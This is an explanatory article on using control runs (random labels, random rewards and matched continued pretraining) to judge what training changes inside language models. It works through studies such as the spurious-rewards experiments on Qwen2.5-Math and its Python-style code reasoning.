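# Control runs for judging what training changes inside a language model: random labels, random rewards and matched continued pretraining

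## Why a before-and-after comparison needs a control run

A control run is a second training run that starts from the same model as the run under study and repeats it as closely as possible, but without the signal being tested. To find out what a model gained from rewards for correct answers, for example, researchers train a second copy with rewards unrelated to correctness. A change that appears equally in both copies can't have been caused by rewarding correct answers.

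A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an optimizer shifts the weights slightly to make the true tokens more probable. The gradient determines the direction of the shift, and the learning rate scales its size. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own answers instead. The model generates several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same question. A program checks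 each final result, and the optimizer makes the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less so.

Comparing copies of a model saved before and after a training stage can reveal a change inside it, but can't establish that the change came from what the training taught. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) compares 13 saved copies from one RLVR run, during which first-try accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.613. A probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, detected one kind of arithmetic error in the reasoning steps about equally well throughout (0.798 to 0.840, where 0.5 is chance), but the probing did find change at the output token. The steady result in the reasoning steps hardly needs a control run, since there is no change to explain. The change at the output token does need one, because the 13 copies show that it happened during training but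 not that correct rewards were necessary for it.

### Why zero is the wrong yardstick

The optimizer changes a model's weights whenever the gradient is not exactly zero, and even nonsense training data produces a gradient. A plain before-and-after comparison therefore wrongly assumes that the model would have stayed the same if it hadn't learned what the training was meant to teach.

The clearest demonstration so far uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) ran DPO on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with 10,000 such pairs, then repeated the run from the same starting point with the "better" and "worse" labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The prompts, answers and amount of training were identical, but the second run had no net preference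 to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance.

Their weights had nevertheless changed in nearly the same way. The two updates were the same size. Their stable ranks, which fall as an update concentrates in a few directions, were 0.053 and 0.055, against 0.436 for random noise. The real update's directions overlapped with the control's by 0.27, about as much as with those of a second real run (0.28). Anyone who had examined only the real DPO model would have found a concentrated, clearly non-random update and could have published it as the effect of preference learning, although preference learning explained almost none of it. This is one small model with fairly weak preference learning, and the control still shared the unswapped half of its pairs with the real run, so the result may not carry over to heavier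 training.

Behavior also drifts during training, so a shift in a trait can only be interpreted by comparing it with that drift. Work on subliminal learning, in which a trait such as a fondness for some animal passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, therefore needs a comparison run on data without the trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of naming the animal changed in that run too. It rose for some animals, fell for others, and sometimes rose and then fell back. Traits that were more probable at the start fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another).

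Comparing a result against random noise takes less compute than a second training run, and it catches some errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain regions using a standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a probe for the sentiment of film reviews still achieves better than trivial accuracy. It proposes testing every finding against an explicit null model, such as the same network with randomized weights or a partly trained copy.

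A random change to the weights is too weak a control, though, for a claim about what a training stage taught. The fair comparison is with another trained model that still works. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of satellite-imagery models, found that fine-tuning disturbed the dominant directions of the pretrained weights much more than a random update of the same size did. The size of the update therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, but the result doesn't show whether it mattered what the model was taught. Altaf found that even the difference between two unrelated trained models looks far from random. A random update is also an unrealistic substitute for different training. When Altaf added one as large as the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%, whereas the model with the real update scored 64.5%.

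### What researchers measure

"Internal change" covers several measurements, and they can disagree about the same pair of models.

Weight distance is the size of the difference between the weights before and after training, usually given as a share of the original weights' size. For the OLMo 2 1B model, Altaf reports 9.8% for the fine-tuning stage and under half a percent for the later reinforcement learning stage. Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that are identical before and after training, and it depends heavily on the number format. The common bf16 format keeps only eight significant bits, so rounding can erase a small change. In Altaf's first attempts, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights were unchanged. With a finer format, at most about one in 100,000 was unchanged.

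To measure activation differences, researchers run the same text through both models and compare their activations, often by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures representation similarity by checking whether inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. Researchers train a crosscoder to reconstruct both models' activations from one shared dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature that matters for only one model may be something that training added or removed.

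Activation patching tests whether an activation has a causal effect on the output. The experimenter copies an activation from one computation into another, for example from the trained model into the untrained one, and records whether the output changes. This is the most direct of these measures, but it can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that results depend on the design of the experiment and that redundant pathways can hide an effect.

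How much fine-tuning appears to change a model can depend on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.960 to their pretrained versions throughout training. When the same activations were expressed as features of a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary built for a single model), the similarity fell as low as 0.557. A reader could conclude that fine-tuning barely changed the model or changed it drastically, depending on which number they saw. To judge either number, they need the same measurement from a control run.

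### How a coin toss produces an update

That random labels have a gradient is easy to accept, since the model is at least copying something. For random rewards it is less obvious, and the arithmetic of one popular RLVR algorithm helps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G rollouts for each question and gives each rollout an advantage:

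$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and coin tosses give three of the answers a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The normalized reward is therefore (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, for each of the three answers, and (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77, for each of the other five. Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, as in the worked example in Hugging Face's course, which would change these values to +1.21 and −0.72. Either way, all eight answers give the optimizer a non-zero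 training signal, even though the rewards are random.

They are also as strong as real ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G rollouts earn a reward of 1, the update for that question is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where the two s terms are the average directions that would make the rewarded and the unrewarded rollouts more probable. They write of correct and incorrect answers, but nothing in the algebra depends on what the marks mean. Three lucky rollouts out of eight give the same multiplier, 0.484, as three correct ones. The coin changes only which rollouts fall on which side.

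*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantages cancel when averaged over every possible outcome of the coin tosses. But a training run gets only one sequence of tosses, and its result depends on that sequence. This would be true even without clipping, the rule that limits how far one update may shift a token's probability, but clipping also complicates the average.

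A constant reward gives all eight rollouts the same score, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and GRPO conventionally sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient, leaving only the KL penalty, an optional term that pulls the model back toward a reference copy. At the start the model is identical to that copy, so the penalty has no effect either. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by setting the probability of a reward to zero, and the model did not change. A constant-reward run therefore ends with the same model it started with, and using it as a control only repeats the before-and-after comparison.

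The formula also shows that a run with coin-toss rewards would update on many more questions than a run with correct rewards and the same number of steps. With a fair coin and eight rollouts, all eight rewards agree in only one of 128 groups on average, so nearly every question produces an update. With correct rewards, many questions produce none because the model gets all eight rollouts right or all eight wrong. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. An experimenter could avoid this mismatch by shuffling the checker's real rewards within each group. The shuffled rewards would still reflect how hard each question is but would no longer favor correct answers.

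### Three controls and what they can match

Fine-tuning on random labels keeps the inputs but reassigns the labels at random. Reinforcement learning with random rewards keeps the questions and the algorithm but assigns rewards at random instead of checking the answers. Both are content-free controls because their labels or rewards carry no information about the task. Matched continued pretraining trains the starting model further on ordinary text, which has content but not the content under study. It uses the same number of steps, number of tokens or amount of computation as the target run (the run whose effect is being judged).

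| Held fixed | Random labels | Random rewards | Matched continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompts or inputs | yes | yes | no |
| Steps | yes | yes | yes, but token counts may then differ |
| Learning rate | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of rewards | no rewards; label frequencies can match | on average, or exactly by shuffling | no rewards |
| Sampled answers | none sampled | first batch only, unless both runs use stored rollouts | none sampled |
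| Size of weight change | needs checking afterwards | needs checking afterwards | needs checking afterwards |

Matching two runs on one quantity often leaves them unequal on another. Altaf trained one run on instructions and another on Python code, using the same number of tokens for each. Because code files are long, the code run took about 700 optimizer steps, while the instruction-tuning run took 1,850. Matching on computation creates a larger mismatch for RLVR, which spends much of its computation generating answers (*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question) rather than updating weights.

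Training on sampled answers also makes two runs harder to match. After the first update the two models differ, so they write different answers and then train on different text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing a set of sampled answers with their random rewards and training two models on exactly that set. Both models also start with identical values for LoRA, the small trainable add-on that is adjusted in place of the full weights. The paper compares two starting models, but the same method could compare correct with random rewards. A yoked control matches the rewards instead, by giving a twin model whatever rewards its partner earned, in the same order, regardless of the twin's own answers.

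No training setting fixes the last row of the table, the distance the model moves from its starting point. Two runs with the same number of steps and the same learning rates can still move it different distances. If an experimenter doesn't report the distance, readers can't tell whether a difference in features comes from what the model was taught or just from one run moving it further.

### Random rewards and spurious rewards

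The difference between "random" and "spurious" rewards matters for a control run, though the literature often uses the terms interchangeably. Chen and colleagues define a random reward as independent of both the question and the answer and equal to 1 with probability one half. A spurious reward is any reward not tied to correctness, and Mao and colleagues treat random rewards as the special case with zero correlation.

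Shao and colleagues tested two spurious rewards that carry information. Their format reward goes to any answer containing a non-empty boxed expression, right or wrong. It teaches the model to finish and to put its result where a checker can find it, as correct-answer rewards also do. For their wrong-answer reward, they take the model's majority-vote answer to each question, keep only the questions where that answer is wrong, and reward rollouts that match it. They suggest this could help because many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward may favor largely sound reasoning, and because a rollout must reach an extractable answer to be rewarded. The filtering also means that the wrong-answer run trains on a different set of questions.

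A comparison with format rewards estimates what rewarding correctness adds once the model has learned to format its answers, and a comparison with random rewards estimates what an informative reward adds. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards bring in no information about which answers are correct. This holds even when scores rise, as they did by 21.4 points for one Qwen model in experiments by Shao and colleagues. Any improvement under random rewards has to come from the starting model and the prompts.

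### The precedent of control tasks

Probing research faced the same problem years earlier. If a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy, the model may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its labeled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the probe again on a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

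On ELMo, an early language model, a simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes have nearly the same raw accuracy, but the second can memorize most of the random tags. Subtracting the control score can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher raw accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4.

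Control tasks hold the model fixed and vary what the probe learns. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a control for training itself. It tested whether success on a reasoning task came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning that preceded the test. In one task, the model compared two people's ages. The control reduced each sentence to the two numbers and a blank, with meaningless words as the possible answers. RoBERTa-Large was nearly perfect on full sentences but fell to chance on the control, which points to knowledge from pretraining. A version of BERT lost much less accuracy, a sign that it had partly learned the task during fine-tuning.

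*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this method in one of its controls. It shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in the text, so that a probe gains nothing by merely recognizing the position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, have drawn criticism that also applies to control runs. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), random tags make an unnatural task because each word always has the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. The best strategy is then to memorize the tags. A control can therefore differ from the real task in ways its designer didn't intend. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe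 was attached to a model with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe's own capacity, it would have stayed the same. How well a probe learns random labels therefore depends partly on the model's representations, and this dependence is likely to be stronger when the random labels are used to train the whole network.

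## Fine-tuning on random labels

Neural networks can memorize random labels. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers fit CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with almost no training errors even after random labels replaced the true ones. In 2020 Maennel and colleagues found that training on random labels also aligns the first layer's weights with the main directions in which the images vary. A network trained this way therefore learns something about its inputs even though the labels teach it nothing about the task.

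### More randomness, more change

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, used random labels to judge how much fine-tuning changes a network internally. They pretrained a small network with four convolutional blocks and one output layer on the CIFAR-10 training images. They then fine-tuned copies on 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, varying the labels, and used CKA to compare each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

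Some copies trained on the true labels. Others trained on shifted labels, which raise every class number by the same amount, so that every cat becomes a deer and every deer a dog. The partly and fully random labels came from the rule

$$y_d = (y + Y) \bmod 10$$

where y is the true class number and Y is a random whole number from 0 to d, all equally likely. Setting d to 0 keeps the true labels. With d = 1, about half the images move to the next class. With d = 9, every label is equally likely whatever the image shows.

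Training on true labels hardly changed the early layers, which is unsurprising for new images of a familiar kind. Shifted labels changed them more, and random labels changed them much more still. The more random the labels, the greater the change. The same pattern appeared when the fine-tuning images were photographs of house numbers. Although these images were unfamiliar, training on their real labels changed the early layers much less than training on random labels for CIFAR-10 did.

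A content-free control can therefore change a network more than the real task does, so the control's change is not a minimum that any training produces. Subtracting it from the real task's change to isolate the task's effect would be a mistake, and in this experiment would give a negative number.

In networks trained from scratch, by contrast, random labels caused less change than true labels, especially in the early layers. An untrained network has no useful features to lose, and training on true labels tends to build features that many images share. A pretrained network already gives images of the same class similar activations, and random labels force it to tell those images apart. Goerttler and Obermayer describe the result as unlearning. After fine-tuning on fully random labels, the activations were closer to the untrained network's than to the pretrained network's. The weights need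 not have returned to their initial values for this to happen. An untrained network's activations mostly reflect the raw pixels, so any network that stops grouping images by class may come to resemble it.

### What memorizing costs

A label drawn uniformly from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, and nothing in the image helps to predict it. The network therefore has to store about 16,600 bits to reproduce 5,000 such labels. With d = 1, it has to store one bit per image, or 5,000 bits. Shifted labels require only about 3 bits in total, because a single number from 1 to 9 describes the whole change. True labels require new information only about images that the pretrained network would get wrong.

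The amount of information each set of labels adds correctly ranks random labels far above the rest, but it doesn't predict the size of the change. Shifted labels add almost no information, yet training on them still disturbed the early layers. This is likely because the pretrained network gets nearly every image wrong at first, and the resulting gradients reach every layer before the output layer has adjusted.

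The output layer's limited capacity helps explain why memorizing spreads through the network. Each of the four blocks halves the height and width of a 32-by-32-pixel image, so the output layer receives 2 × 2 × 64 = 256 numbers. According to a classical result, a linear layer with 256 inputs can usually separate two randomly labeled groups only if they total no more than about 512 examples. Any two of the ten classes here total about 1,000, so earlier layers must also change for the network to fit all the labels. In the from-scratch experiments, a few random labels mainly affected the last layer, while larger sets also affected earlier layers.

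Yauney and Mimno (2021), in *Comparing Text Representations*, offer a way to estimate how awkward a set of labels is for a given model without training anything. They adapt a measure called data-dependent complexity:

$$\mathrm{DDC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}}$$

Here **y** is the vector of labels for n documents, and **H** is the matrix of similarities between each pair of documents in the chosen representation. Inverting **H** gives the strong patterns of similarity little weight in the score and the weak ones a lot. Labels that follow the strong patterns therefore get a low score, while random labels spread over all the patterns and usually get a high one. In the simple two-layer network for which the theory holds, a lower score means faster training.

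Yauney and Mimno applied the measure to a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. When they represented the texts with simple word counts, nearly 30% of random labelings in one sample scored as easier than the real labels. Embeddings from a pretrained language model separated real from random labels 72 times as strongly. This suggests that the better a model's pretraining suits a task, the more extra work a random-label control creates. But when they labeled forum posts by whether each appeared before or after noon, the real labels scored as harder than every random labeling they tried.

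### Random labels in language models

Two language-model studies from autumn 2026 compare the internal changes from training with those from training on randomized labels. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on four versions of a dataset, each containing 20,000 ordinary conversations. Two versions added 1,994 questions asking whether a human or an AI had written a German news text, one with correct answers and the other with random answers. The third version instead added an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same texts, and the fourth had no added questions.

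Training on correct answers improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages. Training on random answers barely changed its judgments, but it also reorganized the activations at the position where the model gives its answer. Without that control, readers could easily have credited the reorganization to the model learning what AI text looks like. Ordinary post-training also has its clearest effect at the answer position. Laubrock trained probes on the activations of six base models and applied them to the post-trained versions. Averaged across models, the probes lost at most 0.15 points of sensitivity (on a scale where 0 is chance) over the text itself, but 0.7 to 1.9 points at the answer position in the upper layers.

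Memorization probably played little part in that result. Each random two-way answer carries one bit, so the whole set holds about 2,000 bits, and the model went through the data only once. The run mostly shows the effect of practicing the question format.

Altaf's half-swapped preference control also involved little memorizing, which may be why its update was no larger than the real run's. Before training, the DPO loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. The swapped run averaged 0.83, worse than the untrained model, so it had clearly not fitted its labels. It, too, had seen each pair only once.

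Altaf's other control comes closer to the image result. When a model is trained to predict the next word, that word is the label, and Altaf made it almost unpredictable by scrambling the word order of Wikipedia articles. Over three passes through the data, scrambled text moved the weights of SmolLM2-360M about 20% further than intact text did (20.8 against 17.4). In Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was only 2%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Altaf trained each model on scrambled text only once and scrambling disrupts the inputs as well as the labels.

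Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, used permuted labels as a control to test whether fine-tuning makes BERT, an early language model, group pairs of concepts by relation. The task was to sort 3,600 pairs into three kinds of relation, such as part and whole ("wheel" and "car"). Fine-tuning on the true labels raised accuracy from 79% to 90%, and raised the correlation between the model's similarity structure and the true relations from 0.04 to 0.77. With permuted labels, accuracy stayed near chance (one third), and the activations formed no clusters by relation.

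That is good evidence that the clusters depend on the real labels. We can't infer from it how far permuted labels moved the activations, because activations can move a long way without forming those clusters. It's also unclear whether Gawin trained BERT in the control or only a classifier on top of it. If only the classifier was trained, the activations would not have changed, and the control would just repeat the "before" measurement.

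Labels can be arbitrary without being random. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with unrelated symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Each symbol always stood for the same class within a prompt, so training taught the model to work out the task from the examples. When the labels in a prompt contradicted their usual meaning, Flan-PaLM-62B followed them 57.5% of the time after symbol tuning, compared with 24.2% after the same number of steps of ordinary instruction tuning. Symbol tuning is therefore unsuitable as a content-free control, because it teaches the model a skill of its own.

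A control can also randomize only part of what the model learns to write. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations, with or without a written explanation after each score. They then kept the correct scores and replaced the explanations with random words. Four of the five kinds of random words made the ratings more accurate than no explanation did, and real explanations did better still. For the naturalness of chatbot conversations, the squared error was 0.0184 without explanations, 0.0171 with words drawn from the real explanations in proportion to their frequency, and 0.0126 with real explanations. Words drawn from a whole dictionary gave no consistent benefit.

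Part of the gain therefore didn't depend on the explanations making sense. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that reduces overfitting, though they didn't test this separately. They also report that models trained with real explanations are less certain in their later layers and more certain at the last one than models trained with none, and interpret this as more thorough deliberation. The random-word models would have been a better control, since they also learned to write a long string of words after each score.

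### Which labels to draw, and when to stop

An experimenter can randomize labels by shuffling the real ones or by drawing new ones with equal probability for each class. The choice makes little difference with ten balanced classes. But if there are two classes and one holds 90% of the examples, shuffled labels would still be correct 82% of the time, and memorizing them would take about 0.47 bits each. Evenly drawn labels would be correct half the time and take a full bit each. Shuffling keeps the class frequencies but leaves the control close to the real task. Drawing labels evenly removes more of the task but also changes the model by teaching it false class frequencies.

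In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a model learns a teacher model's choices between pairs of ordinary words. One control shuffles those choices across prompts but keeps the same prompts, data order, optimizer and number of updates. Another control uses the word that the public model already preferred as the label. If training starts from that public model, the model has almost nothing to memorize, so this control should come much closer than random labels do to the minimum change that training causes.

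It also matters whether each example keeps its random label. A model can memorize a fixed label over several passes through the data. If the experimenter draws new labels on every pass, the best the model can do is predict how common each label is. Duplicates cause a similar problem on a small scale, because a model can't fit two identical texts with different labels. In one of Yauney and Mimno's samples, a single such pair raised the complexity score from just under 3.0 to 4.2. They also advise comparing real labels with many random labelings, since one draw can be misleading. They could use hundreds because they trained no models, while someone running full fine-tuning might manage three or four.

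The stopping point probably matters most. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, they have trained on the same inputs, but the control will usually have a much higher training loss and may still be memorizing its labels. If both stop at the same training loss, the control will usually need more steps, so the effects of random labels are mixed with those of longer training. Equal loss also doesn't mean that the models have learned equally well, since one may have learned a general rule while the other memorized individual examples.

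None of these studies compares the two stopping rules. Matching the number of training steps is suited to testing what the same amount of optimization would have done without the signal, while matching the loss is suited to testing whether fitting any labels this closely would have had the same effect. If the learning rate is constant, one long control run can answer both questions, provided the experimenter saves copies of the model along the way.

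## Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes raises a model's test scores, whereas fine-tuning on random labels rarely makes a model better at its task. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B by coin toss, its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with 78.5% when they rewarded correct answers. They posted the experiment in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

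### Five rewards, one training setup

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba made by training a general Qwen2.5 model further on mathematics. It has become a popular starting point for RLVR experiments. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions. The optimizer processed these 1,024 rollouts in eight batches of 128, updating the weights after each batch. Training used a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and no KL penalty. One run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

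The runs differed only in their reward, except that the wrong-answer run also used a filtered question set. Ground-truth, format, wrong-answer and random rewards were used in one run each. In the random run, each rollout had a 50% chance of a reward. A fifth run used a majority-vote reward for answers that matched the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts, right or wrong.

### How much the scores rose

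The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, with one attempt at each. After 300 training steps, ground-truth rewards had raised the score by 29.1 points, majority-vote rewards by 27.1, wrong-answer rewards by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4 and format rewards by 13.8. Training on a single question with its correct answer, a method other researchers had proposed, raised it by 26.0.

Shao and colleagues point out that the coin-toss result can't be due to most of the rewarded answers being correct. GRPO penalizes the answers that get no reward, and if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

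In the final scores, the random-reward run reproduced 74% of the gain from ground-truth rewards. This share depends on when training stops, because random rewards work slowly. At step 150, the random-reward model had gained 15.6 points, 54% of the ground-truth model's 28.8. Only the ground-truth run had almost finished improving by then.

The published gains also changed between versions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by co-author Nathan Lambert, lists first-release gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 19.8 for format rewards and 15.8 for random rewards. Format rewards were ahead of random ones in that release but well behind them in the June paper. The broad result held in both versions, but readers probably shouldn't rely much on the exact ranking of the weaker rewards.

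Results on harder tests were mixed. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, all five rewards raised the score. The June text lists the same gains from format, wrong-answer and random rewards on AMC as on MATH-500, which looks like a copying error, so the sizes of the AMC gains are probably unreliable. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a more difficult competition, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, format rewards 10.3, and wrong-answer and random rewards 10.2 each.

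The 2025 AIME questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage on these questions, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because the new questions differ more from what Qwen learned in pretraining. Contamination of the older tests is another possible explanation. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful.

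### Rewarding one rollout in a thousand

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 to test whether the original probability of 0.5 mattered. In each run, accuracy fluctuated at first and then rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

The gain doesn't seem to require many rewarded answers. At the lowest reward probability, 0.001, a round of 1,024 rollouts yields about one reward on average, and over a third of rounds yield none. Under GRPO, a question has no effect on training if all its rollouts score the same, so a typical round had one question with any effect, compared with nearly 64 at a probability of 0.5. The model still improved by a similar amount, perhaps partly because optimizers commonly rescale small gradients.

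### The effect depends on the model

Shao and colleagues then trained nine other models in the same way. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under every reward, but random rewards took over 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on AMC.

The general-purpose 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models improved clearly on MATH-500 and AMC under all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues don't include random rewards in this finding, and they report that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. So even within the Qwen family, random rewards help most in the models with extra mathematical training.

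The gain from spurious rewards mostly disappears outside the Qwen family. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data, stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, only ground-truth and majority-vote rewards helped on AIME.

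Low starting scores don't explain the difference. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct began at 36.8% on MATH-500, about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 36.2%. OLMo2-7B began at 9.0%, which left it far more room to improve.

Another test used Qwen models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. These hardly improved under any reward, including the ground-truth one. A control run can't reveal much about such a model, because there is almost no gain to reproduce.

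### Writing code without executing it

Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model writes a short program, writes the output it predicts, and continues from there. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a program for the distance formula and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then worked out the exact answer, 3√13.

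Such predictions can be wrong, as when the model converted 999 to base six and wrote sensible code but predicted 4323 instead of 4343. When the number was changed to 1,000, it used much the same code and got the right answer. But when Shao and colleagues asked the 999 question as a story about counting objects with the digits 0 to 5, the model used no code at all. They conjecture that its pretraining data included many worked solutions with code, and that it draws on them when a question's wording is familiar.

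Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the June version gives 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% fits the overall score. Since 65% of answers contained code, 28.0% on the rest gives an average of 49.4%, while 35.0% would give 51.8%.

During training, code use rose to around 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards. Under random rewards it climbed more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. Ground-truth rewards also raised it sharply at first, but it then fell as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. By step 150 the five models differed in how they answered much more than in how well:

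| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers with code | Share of gain from questions that switched to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.4% | 65.0% | |
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 47.4% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72.4% | 50% |
| Wrong answer | 73.6% | 86.0% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93.2% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82.0% | 82% |

The last column, calculated from the question counts in the paper's diagrams, covers questions that the model answered in ordinary language before training and with code afterwards. Shao and colleagues report only the average across the five rewards, 58.3%, but the share varies widely between rewards. Switching to code accounts for most of the gain under random rewards but a quarter under ground-truth rewards, where 43% comes from questions that the model answered in ordinary language both times.

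After training, the random-reward model used code more often but was no better at using it. The clearest evidence is from the 268 questions it answered with code both before and after training, on which its accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. With ground-truth rewards, accuracy on the corresponding group rose from 63.6% to 72.1%.

These shares aren't causal estimates, because they sort questions by what the model did after training. Before training, the model mostly got the questions it answered in ordinary language wrong, so those had the most room for improvement. Even under random rewards, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 93.9% on the few questions (about 33) that the model answered without code both before and after training, so something besides code must have improved there.

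In the table, the ground-truth and majority-vote models scored within two points of each other, yet one used code in under half its answers and the other in nearly three quarters. If a researcher compared their activations while each model wrote its own answers, much of the difference could come from one writing more Python and the other more English. Running both models on the same text would avoid this. The choice of checkpoint also matters, since a ground-truth model from the first 15 steps would have looked much more like the others.

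### Forcing and penalizing code

Code and accuracy could be linked because the model uses code more often on easier questions. Shao and colleagues tested this by making the model use code. They did no training and only forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It fell for most other models, including Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (from 36.8% to 15.2%) and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B (from 41.6% to 22.2%).

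They also trained models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its answers, and both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening. The other models improved little.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, benefited from using less code. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its answers, and those answers were 39.9% accurate, compared with 61.5% for the few without code. When its accuracy improved, 93.9% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. Llama and the base version of OLMo2-7B never wrote code, so training had no existing code use to increase or reduce.

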